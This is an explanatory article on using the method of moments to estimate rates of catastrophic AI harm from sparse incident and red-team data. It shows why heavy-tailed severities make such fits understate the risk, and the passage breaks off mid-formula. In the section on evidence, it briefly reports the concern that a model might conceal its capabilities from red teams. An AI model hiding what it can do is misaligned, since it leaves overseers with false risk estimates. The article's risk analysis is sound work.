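# Can matching moments estimate the rate of rare catastrophic AI failures from a few incidents?

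## From a list of incidents to a rate of catastrophe

The method of moments fits a probability distribution to data. An analyst picks a family of distributions and sets its parameters so that the mean, the variance and, where needed, higher moments equal those of the sample. The method requires little arithmetic and only a few averages as input, which makes it tempting when data are very scarce, as they are for catastrophic failures of artificial intelligence (AI).

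Suppose an analyst has records of 20 AI incidents from the past two years, each with an estimate of the harm in dollars. None of them was a catastrophe. A regulator wants a figure for how often a catastrophe will occur. Other industries have such figures. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites a US aviation rule under which failures that would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours, or once in roughly 114,000 aircraft-years.

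The answer splits into two factors. One is frequency, the number of incidents of any size per year, written λ. The other is severity, the size of the harm done by one incident, written X. If an incident counts as catastrophic once its harm passes some level c, then

$$\text{catastrophe rate} = \lambda \times P(X > c)$$

Actuaries have long divided losses this way, and *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) applies the division to AI. In its model, incidents arrive at random, and each causes a loss drawn from a common severity distribution. The threshold c is a choice. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI systems, insurers use "catastrophe" for losses starting at roughly hundreds of millions of dollars.

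Twenty incidents in two years give an estimate for λ of 10 a year. If incidents arrive independently at a steady rate, a count of 20 has a standard deviation of about 4.5, an error of some 22 percent. This error doesn't account for unreported incidents. A steady rate is also doubtful. Trout and colleagues built an index of incidents involving the most advanced AI systems and found that it roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025. At that pace, about 7 of the 20 incidents would fall in the first year and 13 in the second, and the third year would bring about 27 rather than 10. Usage grew faster, by about 350 percent a year, so the number of incidents per use fell by some 80 percent over the same period. Because a rate per year and a rate per use can move in opposite directions, a rate means little unless its unit is stated. Trout and colleagues call the underlying data too noisy for strong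 conclusions.

These difficulties are ordinary, and at worst they make the estimate of λ wrong by a factor of a few. P(X > c) is harder to estimate because it concerns events larger than any in the data. None of the 20 incidents was a catastrophe, but a catastrophe rate of zero is not credible. Carpenter and colleagues use Nassim Taleb's term "Lucretius problem" for the mistake of assuming that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen. The absence of catastrophes also does little to narrow the range of plausible rates. If one incident in 50 were catastrophic, there would still be a 67 percent chance of seeing no catastrophe in 20 incidents. If one in 1,000 were, the chance would be 98 percent. At 10 incidents a year, the first rate means a catastrophe every 5 years on average, and the second means one every 100 years.

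To get further, the analyst has to assume that small incidents and catastrophes follow the same distribution, fit it to the 20 severities, and use it to calculate the probability of harms greater than c.

### Moments and estimators

A moment is the average of a power of a quantity. The first moment of X is its mean, E[X]; the second is the average of its square, E[X²]; the k-th is E[Xᵏ]. The variance is the second moment minus the square of the first. A sample moment is the same average taken over the data, so the second sample moment of 20 severities is the sum of their squares divided by 20. Squaring gives large incidents most of the weight. One incident of $10 million adds as much to the second sample moment as a hundred incidents of $1 million.

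An estimator is a rule that turns a sample into a guess at an unknown quantity. It is consistent if its guesses converge to the true value as the sample grows without limit. Its bias is the difference, at a given sample size, between the average of its guesses over many hypothetical samples and the true value. An estimator can be consistent and still biased. For example, the average squared distance of the data from their own mean, used as an estimate of the variance, averages (n − 1)/n times the true variance, so it is 5 percent too low on average with 20 incidents and 0.05 percent too low with 2,000. The accuracy of an estimate from 20 incidents depends on the estimator's bias and the spread of its guesses at that sample size, which consistency does not determine.

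### Light and heavy tails

The catastrophe rate depends on how fast the probability falls in the tail of the severity distribution, the part that covers large values. Take two models of severity X, each with a mean of $1 million. The first is an exponential distribution, with P(X > x) = e⁻ˣ and x in millions of dollars. The second has P(X > x) = 1/(1 + x)². At 10 incidents a year, the average wait for an incident above a given level is as follows.

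| Harm of more than | Exponential model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 3 months | 5 months |
| $10 million | 2,200 years | 12 years |
| $100 million | about 3 × 10⁴² years | 1,000 years |

For everyday incidents, the two models give nearly the same probabilities of exceeding a given severity, with the exponential model's slightly higher. But at $10 million, the exponential model's probability is about 180 times lower than the other's. Even so, the chance that a sample of 20 incidents includes none above $10 million is 99.9 percent under the exponential model and 85 percent under the other, so the absence of a large incident hardly favours either. Any evidence that distinguishes the models has to come from the distribution of smaller severities.

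The exponential model has a light tail. The second has a heavy tail, one in which the probability of exceeding x falls roughly as a power of x, here x⁻². Heavy tails have a consequence for moments. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an open textbook by a group of actuaries, gives the k-th moment of a positive loss as

$$E[X^k] = k\int_0^\infty x^{k-1}\,P(X > x)\,dx$$

When P(X > x) falls exponentially, the integral is finite for every k. When it falls only as a power of x, the factor xᵏ⁻¹ outweighs it once k is large enough, and the moment is infinite. Each incident still does finite harm, but the average of Xᵏ never settles at a fixed value, because new extremes keep pushing it up as records accumulate. *Loss Data Analytics* defines a light-tailed loss as one whose moments are all finite, and a heavy-tailed loss as one whose moments are finite only up to some order. Many authors use "heavy-tailed"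 more loosely, applying it, for example, to the lognormal distribution, whose moments are all finite.

The standard model for the upper part of a loss distribution is the generalized Pareto distribution. It describes the amounts by which severities exceed a high threshold. If Y is such an amount, the probability that it is larger than y is

$$P(Y > y) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

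where σ sets the scale and ξ, the tail index, sets how heavy the tail is. Hoffmann and Börner (2018), in *Body and Tail*, recount why the formula has such a wide use: by a theorem that goes back to the 1940s and 1970s, amounts above a threshold come ever closer to this distribution as the threshold rises, for a broad class of underlying distributions. Both models in the table are special cases with the threshold at zero. The exponential is the limit as ξ goes to 0, with σ at $1 million, and the heavy-tailed model has ξ = 1/2 and σ = $500,000. A negative ξ gives a distribution with a maximum, at −σ/ξ.

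For large y, the formula behaves like a constant times y to the power −1/ξ. Substituting this into the integral for the k-th moment shows that, for positive ξ, the k-th moment is finite only if k is smaller than 1/ξ. *Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking* (2024) states the same rule. The mean, σ/(1 − ξ), is finite only if ξ is below 1, and the variance, σ²/((1 − ξ)²(1 − 2ξ)), only if ξ is below 1/2. The third moment, which measures skew, requires ξ below 1/3, and the fourth requires ξ below 1/4. The heavy-tailed model in the table has ξ at exactly 1/2, so its variance is infinite, although its mean is $1 million.

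Cyber insurance is a related case with more data. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, searched insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events that had each hit at least two organisations. They measured size by a weighted count of victims and fitted a power law, in which the probability of exceeding a size x falls as x⁻⁰·⁷⁴. Exceeding a size ten times larger is therefore about 5.5 times less likely. The tail index is 1/0.74, or about 1.35, so even the mean is infinite under this fit.

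Henderson and colleagues multiplied the number of events per year by the probability of exceeding a given size, as in the product above, and extrapolated beyond the largest event in their data, the breach of the file-transfer software MOVEit. They estimated that an event ten times the size of MOVEit would occur once every 28 years on average, and an event a hundred times its size once every 206 years. Over 10,000 resamplings of the data, the standard deviations of these estimates were 40 and 621 years, larger than the estimates themselves. A lognormal distribution also fitted the events marginally better than the power law, though not by enough to decide between them. So even more than 150 events, several times what the AI analyst has, were not enough to determine whether the severity distribution had a finite mean.

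### Two kinds of evidence

The 20 items on an analyst's list might be incident reports or findings from red teams (testers who deliberately try to make a model misbehave). These two sources leave out different things.

An incident report describes a real-world harm or near miss. The AI Incident Database holds over 1,000 of these, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Nobody knows how many incidents happened for each one that reached the database, or whether large ones were more likely to be recorded. Severity is often missing too, or recorded in a form that can't be used to calculate the moments of harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) draws on the MIT AI Incident Tracker, whose data cover 1,498 incidents with severity ratings from 1 to 5, and treats the ratings as ordinal, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. The variance of such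 ratings is not the variance of harm, and because the scale stops at 5, all moments of the ratings are finite however heavy the tail of the harm is.

Red-team findings have the opposite gaps. The testers know which queries they ran and how many, so they can calculate how often the model failed, and they can measure quite small probabilities by sampling its answers repeatedly. But no harm occurred, so the findings contain no values of X. Carpenter and colleagues add that red teams can only look for hazards they have imagined, in test settings they have devised, and that a model might conceal what it can do. Estimating a rate of catastrophe from test failures also requires estimates of how often real users will send such queries and what damage will follow. Murray and colleagues build models that include those quantities (the number of attackers, attempts per attacker per year, the chance of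 success at each step, the damage per success) and use expert judgement to estimate many of them, because there is so little data on harm that AI has actually caused. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise lists incident reports and capability tests as separate kinds of evidence, and finds the historical record sparse or absent for low-probability, high-severity risks in particular.

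An analyst should therefore not pool incidents with red-team findings. Combining a dozen incidents and eight findings gives 20 data points, but their mean and variance don't describe any population of events.

### Reasons to suspect heavy tails in AI harm

No one has yet measured the tail index of AI harm. The suspicion that it is high rests on one argument from insurance and one from theory.

Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works at a company that underwrites AI risk, see "signs of thickening tails". The largest loss from a single incident appears to be growing. In 2022 the notable case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025 a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over false statements in Google's AI search results, which it said had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families had also begun to bring wrongful-death suits. Trout and colleagues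 also note that three providers supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments, so one defect could cause losses at thousands of firms at once. They conclude only that the loss distribution "could become heavy-tailed" if little is done to control the extremes.

Concentration is the stronger part of that argument, because it is a mechanism by which one fault becomes a very large loss. Rising records are weaker evidence, because the expected largest loss rises with the number of incidents under any distribution without a maximum. In the exponential model above, it rises from $3.6 million among 20 incidents to $5.9 million among 200. In the heavy-tailed model, it rises from $7 million to $24 million. A few court cases, chosen because they were striking, are not enough to distinguish between these two patterns. They also can't rule out a light-tailed distribution whose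 scale grows as companies give AI systems more important work.

The theoretical argument comes from *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025). In its toy model, a fluctuating number α represents some pressure on an AI system, such as the computing power behind it or the intensity of attacks on it. Below a critical value of α, the system stays in a safe state and the damage is zero. Above that value, the safe state disappears, the system jumps to a distant one, and the damage depends on the size of the jump. In Perrier's working example, the jump grows as the square root of the overshoot, the amount by which α exceeds the critical value. If the damage is the square of the jump, one of the forms Perrier suggests, it is proportional to the overshoot. Damage then has a heavy tail exactly when the overshoot does, so the assumption about α already determines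 how heavy the tail is.

Perrier also allows for jumps that grow without limit as α falls towards the critical threshold from above. This version produces a power-law tail without any special assumption about extreme values of α, as long as α has some chance of landing just above the threshold. But it assumes that damage is unbounded at the threshold. The paper gives conditions under which a threshold can produce heavy-tailed harm, but it doesn't show that AI systems meet them. It contains no data, and nobody has identified an α for a real system.

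Heavy-tailed AI harm is thus a hypothesis, but it is too plausible for an analyst to ignore. Someone who must name a catastrophe rate now doesn't know whether the variance of the severities is finite, and variance is one of the two numbers that moment matching usually starts from. The question is whether a distribution fitted to the moments of a few incidents or red-team findings can support a stated rate of catastrophe when the variance may be infinite.

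## How the method of moments works and what it guarantees

Karl Pearson introduced the method of moments in *Contributions to the Mathematical Theory of Evolution* (1894) to analyse measurements of 1,000 crabs. The ratio of forehead breadth to body length did not follow a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve. Pearson suspected that the sample contained two kinds of crab, each with its own normal distribution. A mixture of two normal distributions has five unknown parameters: two means, two variances, and the share of crabs in the first group. Pearson calculated the first five moments of the sample and searched for a mixture with the same five moments. This led to an equation of degree nine, which he solved by hand. *Moment Varieties of Gaussian Mixtures* (Améndola, Faugère and Sturmfels, 2015) retraces the algebra.

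### The recipe

Most applications are much easier than the crabs. For a distribution with k parameters, the recipe has three steps:

1. Write the first k moments of the distribution as functions of its k parameters.
2. Replace each of these moments with the corresponding sample moment.
3. Solve the resulting k equations for the parameters.

The Poisson distribution describes how many events occur in a fixed period when they arrive independently at a steady rate. Its single parameter, λ, is also its mean, so the method of moments needs only one equation, which sets λ equal to the sample mean. Suppose the analyst's 20 incidents fell into eight successive quarters as 1, 0, 3, 3, 1, 5, 1 and 6. The estimated rate is then 2.5 incidents per quarter, or 10 a year.

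A normal distribution has two parameters, the mean μ and the variance σ², so it needs two equations:

$$E[X] = \mu, \qquad E[X^2] = \mu^2 + \sigma^2$$

The first equation sets μ equal to the sample mean. Substituting this into the second gives σ² as the average of the squares minus the square of the average. For three incidents that cost $1 million, $1 million and $4 million, the mean is 2 and the mean square is 6, working in millions of dollars, so the fitted variance is 6 − 4 = 2. The fitted normal distribution gives a probability of about 8 percent to negative harm, which makes no sense for severities. The calculation doesn't reveal this problem because it assumes the family of distributions without testing it.

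To estimate a catastrophe rate, the analyst then puts the fitted parameters into the formula for P(X > c). The result depends heavily on the choice of family. The exponential model of the previous section has a mean and standard deviation of $1 million, and at 10 incidents a year it implies a harm above $10 million once in 2,200 years. A lognormal distribution (one in which the logarithm of the severity is normal) with the same mean and standard deviation implies such a harm about once in 140 years. An analyst who knows only the first two moments can't choose between the two models.

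Pearson's crabs raise the same difficulty. In McMaster University's *Karl Pearson's crab data*, a mixture of two normal distributions fits better than a single skewed curve, the Weibull distribution, but the single curve also passes a standard test of fit at the 1 percent level. Without biological evidence, the mixture's good fit did not prove that there were two species.

### What happens in large samples

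The guarantees assume that the observations are independent draws from a distribution in the chosen family. They begin with the law of large numbers. Each sample moment is an average over independent draws, so it converges to the true moment as the number of draws grows, provided that the true moment is finite.

The method of moments is consistent if the moments are finite and the equations can be inverted continuously. Consistency means that the parameter estimates converge to the true values as the sample grows. Continuous inversion means that each set of moments belongs to only one set of parameters and that a small change in the moments makes only a small change in the parameters.

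Consistency does not determine the size of the error, so statisticians usually judge it using asymptotic normality, which means that the distribution of the error multiplied by √n approaches a normal distribution as n grows. The usual error bars come from this result. Pearson and L. N. G. Filon were already calculating "probable errors" for moment estimates in 1898, according to *Karl Pearson*, the University of Southampton's guide to his writings.

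Asymptotic normality requires more than consistency does. The k-th sample moment is an average of the values Xᵏ, and its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n X_i^k\right) = \frac{E[X^{2k}] - \left(E[X^k]\right)^2}{n}$$

The right-hand side contains the moment of order 2k. An analyst who matches the mean and the variance therefore needs a finite second moment for consistency, but a finite fourth moment for normal errors. For the generalized Pareto distribution, consistency requires a tail index ξ below 1/2, and normal errors require ξ below 1/4.

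The remaining step is the delta method, which carries the errors from the moments over to the parameters. If a quantity has approximately normal errors, then a smooth function of it does too, with a standard deviation multiplied by the steepness of the function. Nobel (2022), in *Asymptotic Normality of Method of Moments Estimates*, puts the pieces together in one theorem. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the matched powers of X, and let D be the matrix of derivatives of the moments with respect to the parameters. For large n, the covariance matrix of the estimates is approximately

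$$\frac{1}{n}\,D^{-1}\,\Sigma\,(D^{-1})^{\mathsf T}$$

The theorem requires D to be invertible. If D is nearly singular, some change in the parameters hardly alters the moments, so small errors in the sample moments turn into large errors in the estimates.

High moments are noisy even when all of them are finite. With 20 incidents from the exponential model, the standard deviation of the sample mean is 22 percent of the true mean. The corresponding figure is 50 percent for the second sample moment, 97 percent for the third, and 186 percent for the fourth. A distribution with four parameters would need all four moments. Extra parameters therefore make a model more flexible but force the analyst to use the least reliable averages in the sample.

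### Bias in small samples

The method's variance estimate is biased downward, as described earlier, because the observations' average squared distance from the sample mean is never larger than their average squared distance from the true mean.

For example, a quantity that equals 0 or 1 with equal probability has a true variance of 0.25. A sample of size two is equally likely to be {0, 0}, {0, 1}, {1, 0} or {1, 1}. The variances of these samples are 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, which average 0.125, half the true value. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n doubles each sample variance and removes the bias.

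But the estimate of the standard deviation is still biased after this correction. The square roots of the corrected variances are 0, 0.71, 0.71 and 0, which average 0.35, while the true standard deviation is 0.5. Averaging the values of a curved function, such as the square root, generally gives a different result from applying the function to the average, so an unbiased estimate of a moment can produce a biased estimate of a parameter.

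The probability of a catastrophe is a very curved function of the moments. In the exponential model, with m for the sample mean in millions of dollars, the estimated probability of a harm above $10 million is

$$\hat P(X > 10) = e^{-10/m}$$

The true mean is $1 million, and the true probability that an incident causes more than $10 million in harm is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.000045. Suppose the sample mean is equally likely to be $0.8 million or $1.2 million. It is then unbiased and never wrong by more than 20 percent. At 10 incidents a year, the lower value implies a harm above $10 million about once in 27,000 years, and the higher value about once in 420 years. The two estimated probabilities average 0.00012, or 2.7 times the true probability.

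In samples of 20 incidents from the exponential model, the estimate averages 3.7 times the true probability. About 53 percent of samples give an estimate below the truth, usually only slightly, but a minority with high sample means give overestimates large enough to raise the average. With 2,000 incidents, the bias falls to about 2 percent.

The delta method, the usual way to compute error bars, gives this estimate a standard deviation of 10/√n times the true probability. With 20 incidents, that is 2.2 times the probability, so a symmetric error band would include negative probabilities. Reducing the standard deviation to a tenth of the probability would take 10,000 incidents. These figures assume a favorable case, in which the distribution belongs to a light-tailed family with one parameter and the analyst has guessed that family correctly.

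### Ways the equations can fail

The estimate depends on which moments the analyst matches. A Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean, so the sample variance can also be used to estimate λ, as *Mathematical Statistics Lecture 4* points out. For the eight quarterly counts above, the mean square is 10.25 and the variance is 10.25 − 6.25 = 4, which gives a rate of 16 incidents a year instead of 10. Both estimators are consistent if the counts are Poisson, so they would agree in a very long record. In a short one, the mean is preferable because the estimate from the variance has more than twice the spread at this rate. A large gap between the two estimates may mean that the Poisson model is wrong, for example because the rate of incidents is rising.

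The same counts produce nonsense under another plausible model. Suppose that an unknown number M of AI systems are in use and that each has a probability p of causing one incident in a quarter. The number of incidents per quarter then has a binomial distribution, with mean Mp and variance Mp(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the mean leaves 1 − p, so the moment estimates are

$$\hat p = 1 - \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{mean}}, \qquad \hat M = \frac{\text{mean}}{\hat p}$$

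A sample mean of 2.5 and a sample variance of 4 give p = −0.6 and M ≈ −4.2, which reproduce both sample moments exactly. A binomial distribution's variance is always below its mean, but only barely when p is small, so chance alone will often push the sample variance above the sample mean. The method is therefore prone to negative estimates when individual failures are rare.

Sometimes the parameters look respectable and the data still rule them out. Take the sample {0, 0, 0, 0, 1} and fit a uniform distribution, which spreads probability evenly between a lower limit a and an upper limit b. Its mean is (a + b)/2 and its variance is (b − a)²/12. The sample has mean 0.2 and variance 0.16, and the solution is

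$$\hat a = 0.2 - \sqrt{0.48} \approx -0.49, \qquad \hat b = 0.2 + \sqrt{0.48} \approx 0.89$$

The fitted upper limit is 0.89, which is infeasible because one of the five observations is 1. Fixing the lower limit at zero makes the estimate worse, because the only remaining equation sets the mean equal to half the upper limit, giving an upper limit of 0.4. If the observations were severities, the fitted model would give zero probability to a harm that had already happened. The generalized Pareto distribution can fail in the same way, because it has a maximum whenever its tail index is negative.

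In other cases the equations have no solution. *Optimal estimation of Gaussian mixtures via denoised method of moments* (Wu and Yang, 2018) gives the example of a mixture of two normal distributions that both have a variance of 1. The unknowns are the two means and the share of the first component, so the method uses three moments. Any distance between the means adds to the mixture's variance, so that variance can't be less than 1. If the means coincide, the true variance is exactly 1, and the sample variance can fall below 1 by chance. No choice of parameters then satisfies the equations. This happens about 60 percent of the time with 20 observations and still about half the time in large samples, even though each sample moment becomes more accurate as the sample grows.

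Wu and Yang replace the sample moments with the nearest set that a mixture could have, then solve the moment equations. A solution always exists after this adjustment, but when the two means may be arbitrarily close together, its worst-case error shrinks only as n to the power −1/6, and no other estimator has a better worst-case rate. Halving the error then takes 64 times as much data, compared with 4 times under asymptotic normality. The theorem's condition on D fails here because D is singular when the two means coincide.

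After discarding roots that made no sense, such as those with imaginary standard deviations, Pearson was left with two mixtures that matched all five moments of his crab data. One put 41 percent of the crabs in the first group, and the other put 53 percent there. Pearson chose the first because its sixth moment was closer to the sample's. In *On Two Normal Mixture Models of the Classical Method of Moments*, Lee repeated the calculation on a computer and also tried matching the sixth moment instead of the fifth, but those equations had no solution. Even with 1,000 observations, the analyst could get two answers or none, depending on the choice of fifth equation.

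*Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof that the first six moments determine a mixture of two normal distributions. The theorem assumes exact moments, however, and the sixth moment of a sample is very noisy. *A 120 year old algorithm for learning mixtures of gaussians* (2014) shows that the number of observations needed to estimate the parameters to a fixed accuracy grows as the twelfth power of the standard deviation of the whole mixture. If the data are twice as spread out, the sample has to be about 4,000 times larger to give the same accuracy in the same units. This bound applies to every estimator, not only to moment matching. A list of AI incidents that combines ordinary errors with deliberate attacks could easily be a mixture too, with far fewer than 1,000 entries.

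### Why people still use it

The main alternative, maximum likelihood, chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Method of Moments* notes that maximum likelihood is generally more accurate but sometimes intractable. It requires a formula for the probability of the whole sample (the likelihood) and often a numerical search for the maximum, while moment matching needs neither. Moment matching can fit a two-parameter family from a published mean and standard deviation, even when a company won't release its individual losses.

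Moment estimates are also useful as a first guess. Zuev (2013), in *The Method of Moments*, calls them not optimal but often easy to compute, and recommends them as starting values for methods that improve an estimate step by step. *Loss Data Analytics* likewise suggests that actuaries use simple summaries of the sample to start a more elaborate fit. A starting value only has to be close enough for the search to succeed, so it can be much less accurate than a published catastrophe rate needs to be.

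Economists often use an extension called the generalized method of moments, which allows more equations than parameters. It chooses the parameters that minimize the weighted mismatch between the model's moments and the sample's. This can produce an estimate when no parameters satisfy every equation exactly, but the standard guarantees still require finite moments.

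## Why heavy-tailed severities break moment matching

Any 20 recorded harms have a finite mean and variance, even if the severity distribution they came from has an infinite variance. An analyst can therefore write down the moment equations and usually solve them, whatever the distribution. *Loss Data Analytics* describes the method of moments as unavailable when the moments are infinite, which is true of its guarantees but not of the arithmetic. As a result, the output of a meaningless fit looks the same as that of a sound one.

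### A ceiling on the tail index

*An Asymptotic Framework for Closed-Form Estimators from Surrogate Estimating Equations* (2026) gives a single formula for all the finite moments of the generalized Pareto distribution:

$$E[Y^k] = \frac{k!\,\sigma^k}{(1-\xi)(1-2\xi)\cdots(1-k\xi)}, \qquad k\xi < 1$$

As ξ rises towards 1/k, the last factor in the denominator shrinks to zero and the k-th moment grows without limit. A sample moment is always finite, so matching this expression to it gives a ξ below 1/k.

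Matching the mean and the variance uses k = 1 and k = 2. Write m for the sample mean and v for the sample variance (dividing by n). Setting the distribution's mean, σ/(1 − ξ), equal to m and its variance, m²/(1 − 2ξ), equal to v gives

$$\hat\xi = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{m^2}{v}\right), \qquad \hat\sigma = m\,(1 - \hat\xi)$$

Ramos, Ramos and colleagues (2021) derive the same pair of estimators in *Noniterative Likelihood-Derived Estimation through Auxiliary Estimating Equations*. If the variance equals the squared mean, ξ̂ is zero and the fitted distribution is exponential. If the variance is smaller, ξ̂ is negative and the fitted distribution has a maximum severity.

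A larger sample variance v moves ξ̂ closer to ½, but ξ̂ always stays below ½ because m²/v is positive. The distribution's variance is infinite only when ξ is at least ½, so this method can't give an estimate that implies infinite variance, however large the sample.

With few observations the ceiling is lower still. The ratio of v to m² is greatest when one incident causes all the harm and the others cause none. It then equals n − 1, and

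$$\hat\xi_{\max} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{n-1}\right)$$

For 20 incidents this is 0.474. If the true tail index is 1, or 2, the estimate will still be at most 0.474.

### Twenty artificial incidents

To see what the ceiling does to a catastrophe rate, take a distribution whose tail is known. Let ξ = 1 and σ = 1, so that

$$P(X > x) = \frac{1}{1 + x}$$

This distribution has an infinite mean. Let one unit of severity be $100,000, and let a catastrophe be any harm above 1,000 units, or $100 million. The true probability that an incident is a catastrophe is 1 in 1,001.

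A random sample could be lucky or unlucky, so the example uses 20 severities spaced evenly through the distribution. The severity with a share p of the distribution below it is x = p/(1 − p). Taking p = 0.025, 0.075, 0.125 and so on up to 0.975 gives:

0.03, 0.08, 0.14, 0.21, 0.29, 0.38, 0.48, 0.60, 0.74, 0.90, 1.11, 1.35, 1.67, 2.08, 2.64, 3.44, 4.71, 7.00, 12.33, 39.00

The largest harm in the list is $3.9 million and the median is about $100,000. The list looks like a plausible record of AI incidents, and nothing in it is close to a catastrophe.

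The mean is 3.96 and the variance is 73.1, so

$$\hat\xi = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{3.96^2}{73.1}\right) \approx 0.39, \qquad \hat\sigma \approx 3.96 \times 0.61 \approx 2.40$$

The table compares the probabilities from this fit with the true ones. The last column repeats the fit after removing the largest incident.

| Harm of more than | True probability | Fit to all 20 | Fit to the smallest 19 |
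|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 in 11 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 44 |
| $10 million | 1 in 101 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 80,000 |
| $100 million | 1 in 1,001 | 1 in 438,000 | 1 in 660 million |

The fit to all 20 is good within the range of the data, where it is off by less than a tenth at $1 million. It gets much worse beyond the largest observation. At $100 million the fitted probability is about 2.3 in a million, roughly 440 times too low. At 10 incidents a year, the analyst would tell the regulator to expect a catastrophe once in 44,000 years, when the true figure is once in 100.

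The underestimate grows with the threshold because the fitted tail falls faster than the true one. Far out in the tail, raising the threshold tenfold makes the true probability 10 times smaller. The fitted probability, with a tail index below ½, becomes more than 100 times smaller, so the underestimate grows at least tenfold.

Changing the family doesn't help much. A lognormal distribution with the same mean and variance puts the probability of a catastrophe at about 1 in 1.7 million. In fact, no distribution with these two moments can come near the truth. Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with mean m and variance v, says that

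$$P(X > c) \le \frac{v}{v + (c - m)^2}$$

for any c above the mean. With m = 3.96, v = 73.1 and c = 1,000, the upper limit is 1 in 13,600. An analyst who accepts the sample's mean and variance as the true ones has already ruled out the correct answer, before choosing any family at all.

### The largest incident decides the fit

Removing one incident from the list lowers the fitted probability of a catastrophe by a factor of about 1,500. An incident could realistically be missing because a company settled its worst case in private, or because the analyst closed the list a month before the incident happened.

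An unlucky draw can move the estimate the other way. One in ten random samples of 20 incidents would have a largest severity above 189. If the largest severity were 189 instead of 39, with the other 19 unchanged, the fitted probability would be 1 in 12,000. That is about 55,000 times the estimate from the list of 19 incidents, although the two lists share 19 severities.

Heavy-tailed severities break moment matching because raising values to higher powers gives the large ones more weight. Among the 20 incidents, the one of 39 units accounts for 49 percent of the total harm, 86 percent of the second sample moment, 96 percent of the third and 99 percent of the fourth. This one incident therefore largely determines the sample variance.

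Using higher moments makes matters worse. If the analyst matches the mean and the third moment instead of the mean and the variance, the general formula limits ξ̂ to values below ⅓. For the 20 incidents, the estimate is 0.29, and the estimated probability of a catastrophe falls to about 1 in 11 million. The fitted tail is lighter even though the third moment depends more on the largest incident than the variance does.

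Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, found the same dominance in financial data. For each of 15 markets, he calculated how much of the sum of fourth powers of price changes came from the largest change. The largest change contributed 79 percent for the S&P 500 share index over 56 years and 94 percent for silver over 46 years. Under a normal distribution, it would contribute about 0.8 percent in a record as long as the S&P's.

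Taleb's argument against the method of moments starts from these figures. The error in the sample variance depends on the fourth moment. If one day in half a century determines that moment, nobody knows how far to trust the sample variance, even if the true variance is finite. A different half-century would give different sample moments, and so different parameter estimates. Taleb concludes that moment matching "fails to work" under fat tails, a term he uses for power laws and other distributions with extremely thick tails.

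This argument is too broad. A power law with ξ = 0.1 has finite moments up to the ninth, and a moment fit to it has ordinary normal errors in large samples. But the argument does apply to tail indices between ¼ and ½, where moment matching is consistent but the usual error bars have no basis. An analyst with 20 incidents can't tell which of these cases applies. Taleb points out that a run of small events can't rule out a fat tail, although one enormous event can rule out a thin one.

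### More data help slowly or not at all

The next table repeats the exercise with samples larger than 20 incidents, spaced through the same distribution in the same way, to test whether a longer record would fix the problem.

| Incidents | Mean | Variance | ξ̂ | Fitted probability of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.96 | 73 | 0.393 | 1 in 438,000 |
| 200 | 6.26 | 933 | 0.479 | 1 in 34,000 |
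| 2,000 | 8.56 | 9,780 | 0.496 | 1 in 14,500 |
| 20,000 | 10.87 | 98,600 | 0.499 | 1 in 8,700 |
| True value | infinite | infinite | 1 | 1 in 1,001 |

The tail index settles at ½ instead of 1. With 20,000 incidents, the fitted probability is still almost 9 times too low. Twenty of those incidents have severities above 1,000 units, so simply counting catastrophes would give an estimate of 1 in 1,000.

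The mean and variance don't settle at all. In a sample of n incidents from a distribution with tail index ξ, the largest severity is typically of the order of n to the power ξ. Its k-th power, divided by n, contributes an amount of order

$$n^{k\xi - 1}$$

to the k-th sample moment. If kξ is greater than 1, this contribution grows with n. Here ξ = 1 and k = 2, so the second sample moment grows in proportion to n, and each tenfold increase in data multiplies the variance by roughly ten. As with the largest loss on record, a variance that rises every year may reflect only a longer list of incidents.

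For ξ between ½ and 1, the mean is finite and the sample mean converges to it, but slowly. Its typical error shrinks as n^(−(1 − ξ)) instead of the usual n^(−½). For example, if severities follow a power law in which the probability of exceeding x falls as x^(−1.2), then ξ ≈ 0.83 and the error shrinks as n^(−1/6). Halving the error then takes 2⁶ = 64 times as much data, instead of the usual 4. At ξ = 0.9, it would take 1,024 times as much.

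At these rates, an accurate sample mean requires a very large sample. Taleb calculates how many observations make the sample mean as accurate as 30 observations do for a normal distribution of the same scale. For a one-sided distribution, it takes 737 observations when ξ = 0.67, 1.9 million when ξ = 0.8, and about 2 × 10¹⁴ when ξ = 0.89. These figures are for stable distributions, so the exact numbers would differ for a generalized Pareto distribution. But a record of 20 incidents, or even the thousand or so in the AI Incident Database, is far smaller than the samples needed at ξ = 0.8 or 0.89.

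Analysts will also underestimate the risk more often than they overestimate it. When rare, enormous values make up much of the true mean, most samples contain too few of them and give a mean that is too low, but an occasional sample contains one and gives a mean that is far too high.

### Tail indices in real loss data

Real losses can have heavy tails that look very similar to the artificial sample's. *Loss Data Analytics* analyzes 1,377 claims made in 2010 on an insurance fund for public property in Wisconsin. The mean claim was $26,600, and the variance was about 190 times the square of the mean.

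The textbook fits a Pareto distribution of the form

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{\theta}{x + \theta}\right)^{\alpha}$$

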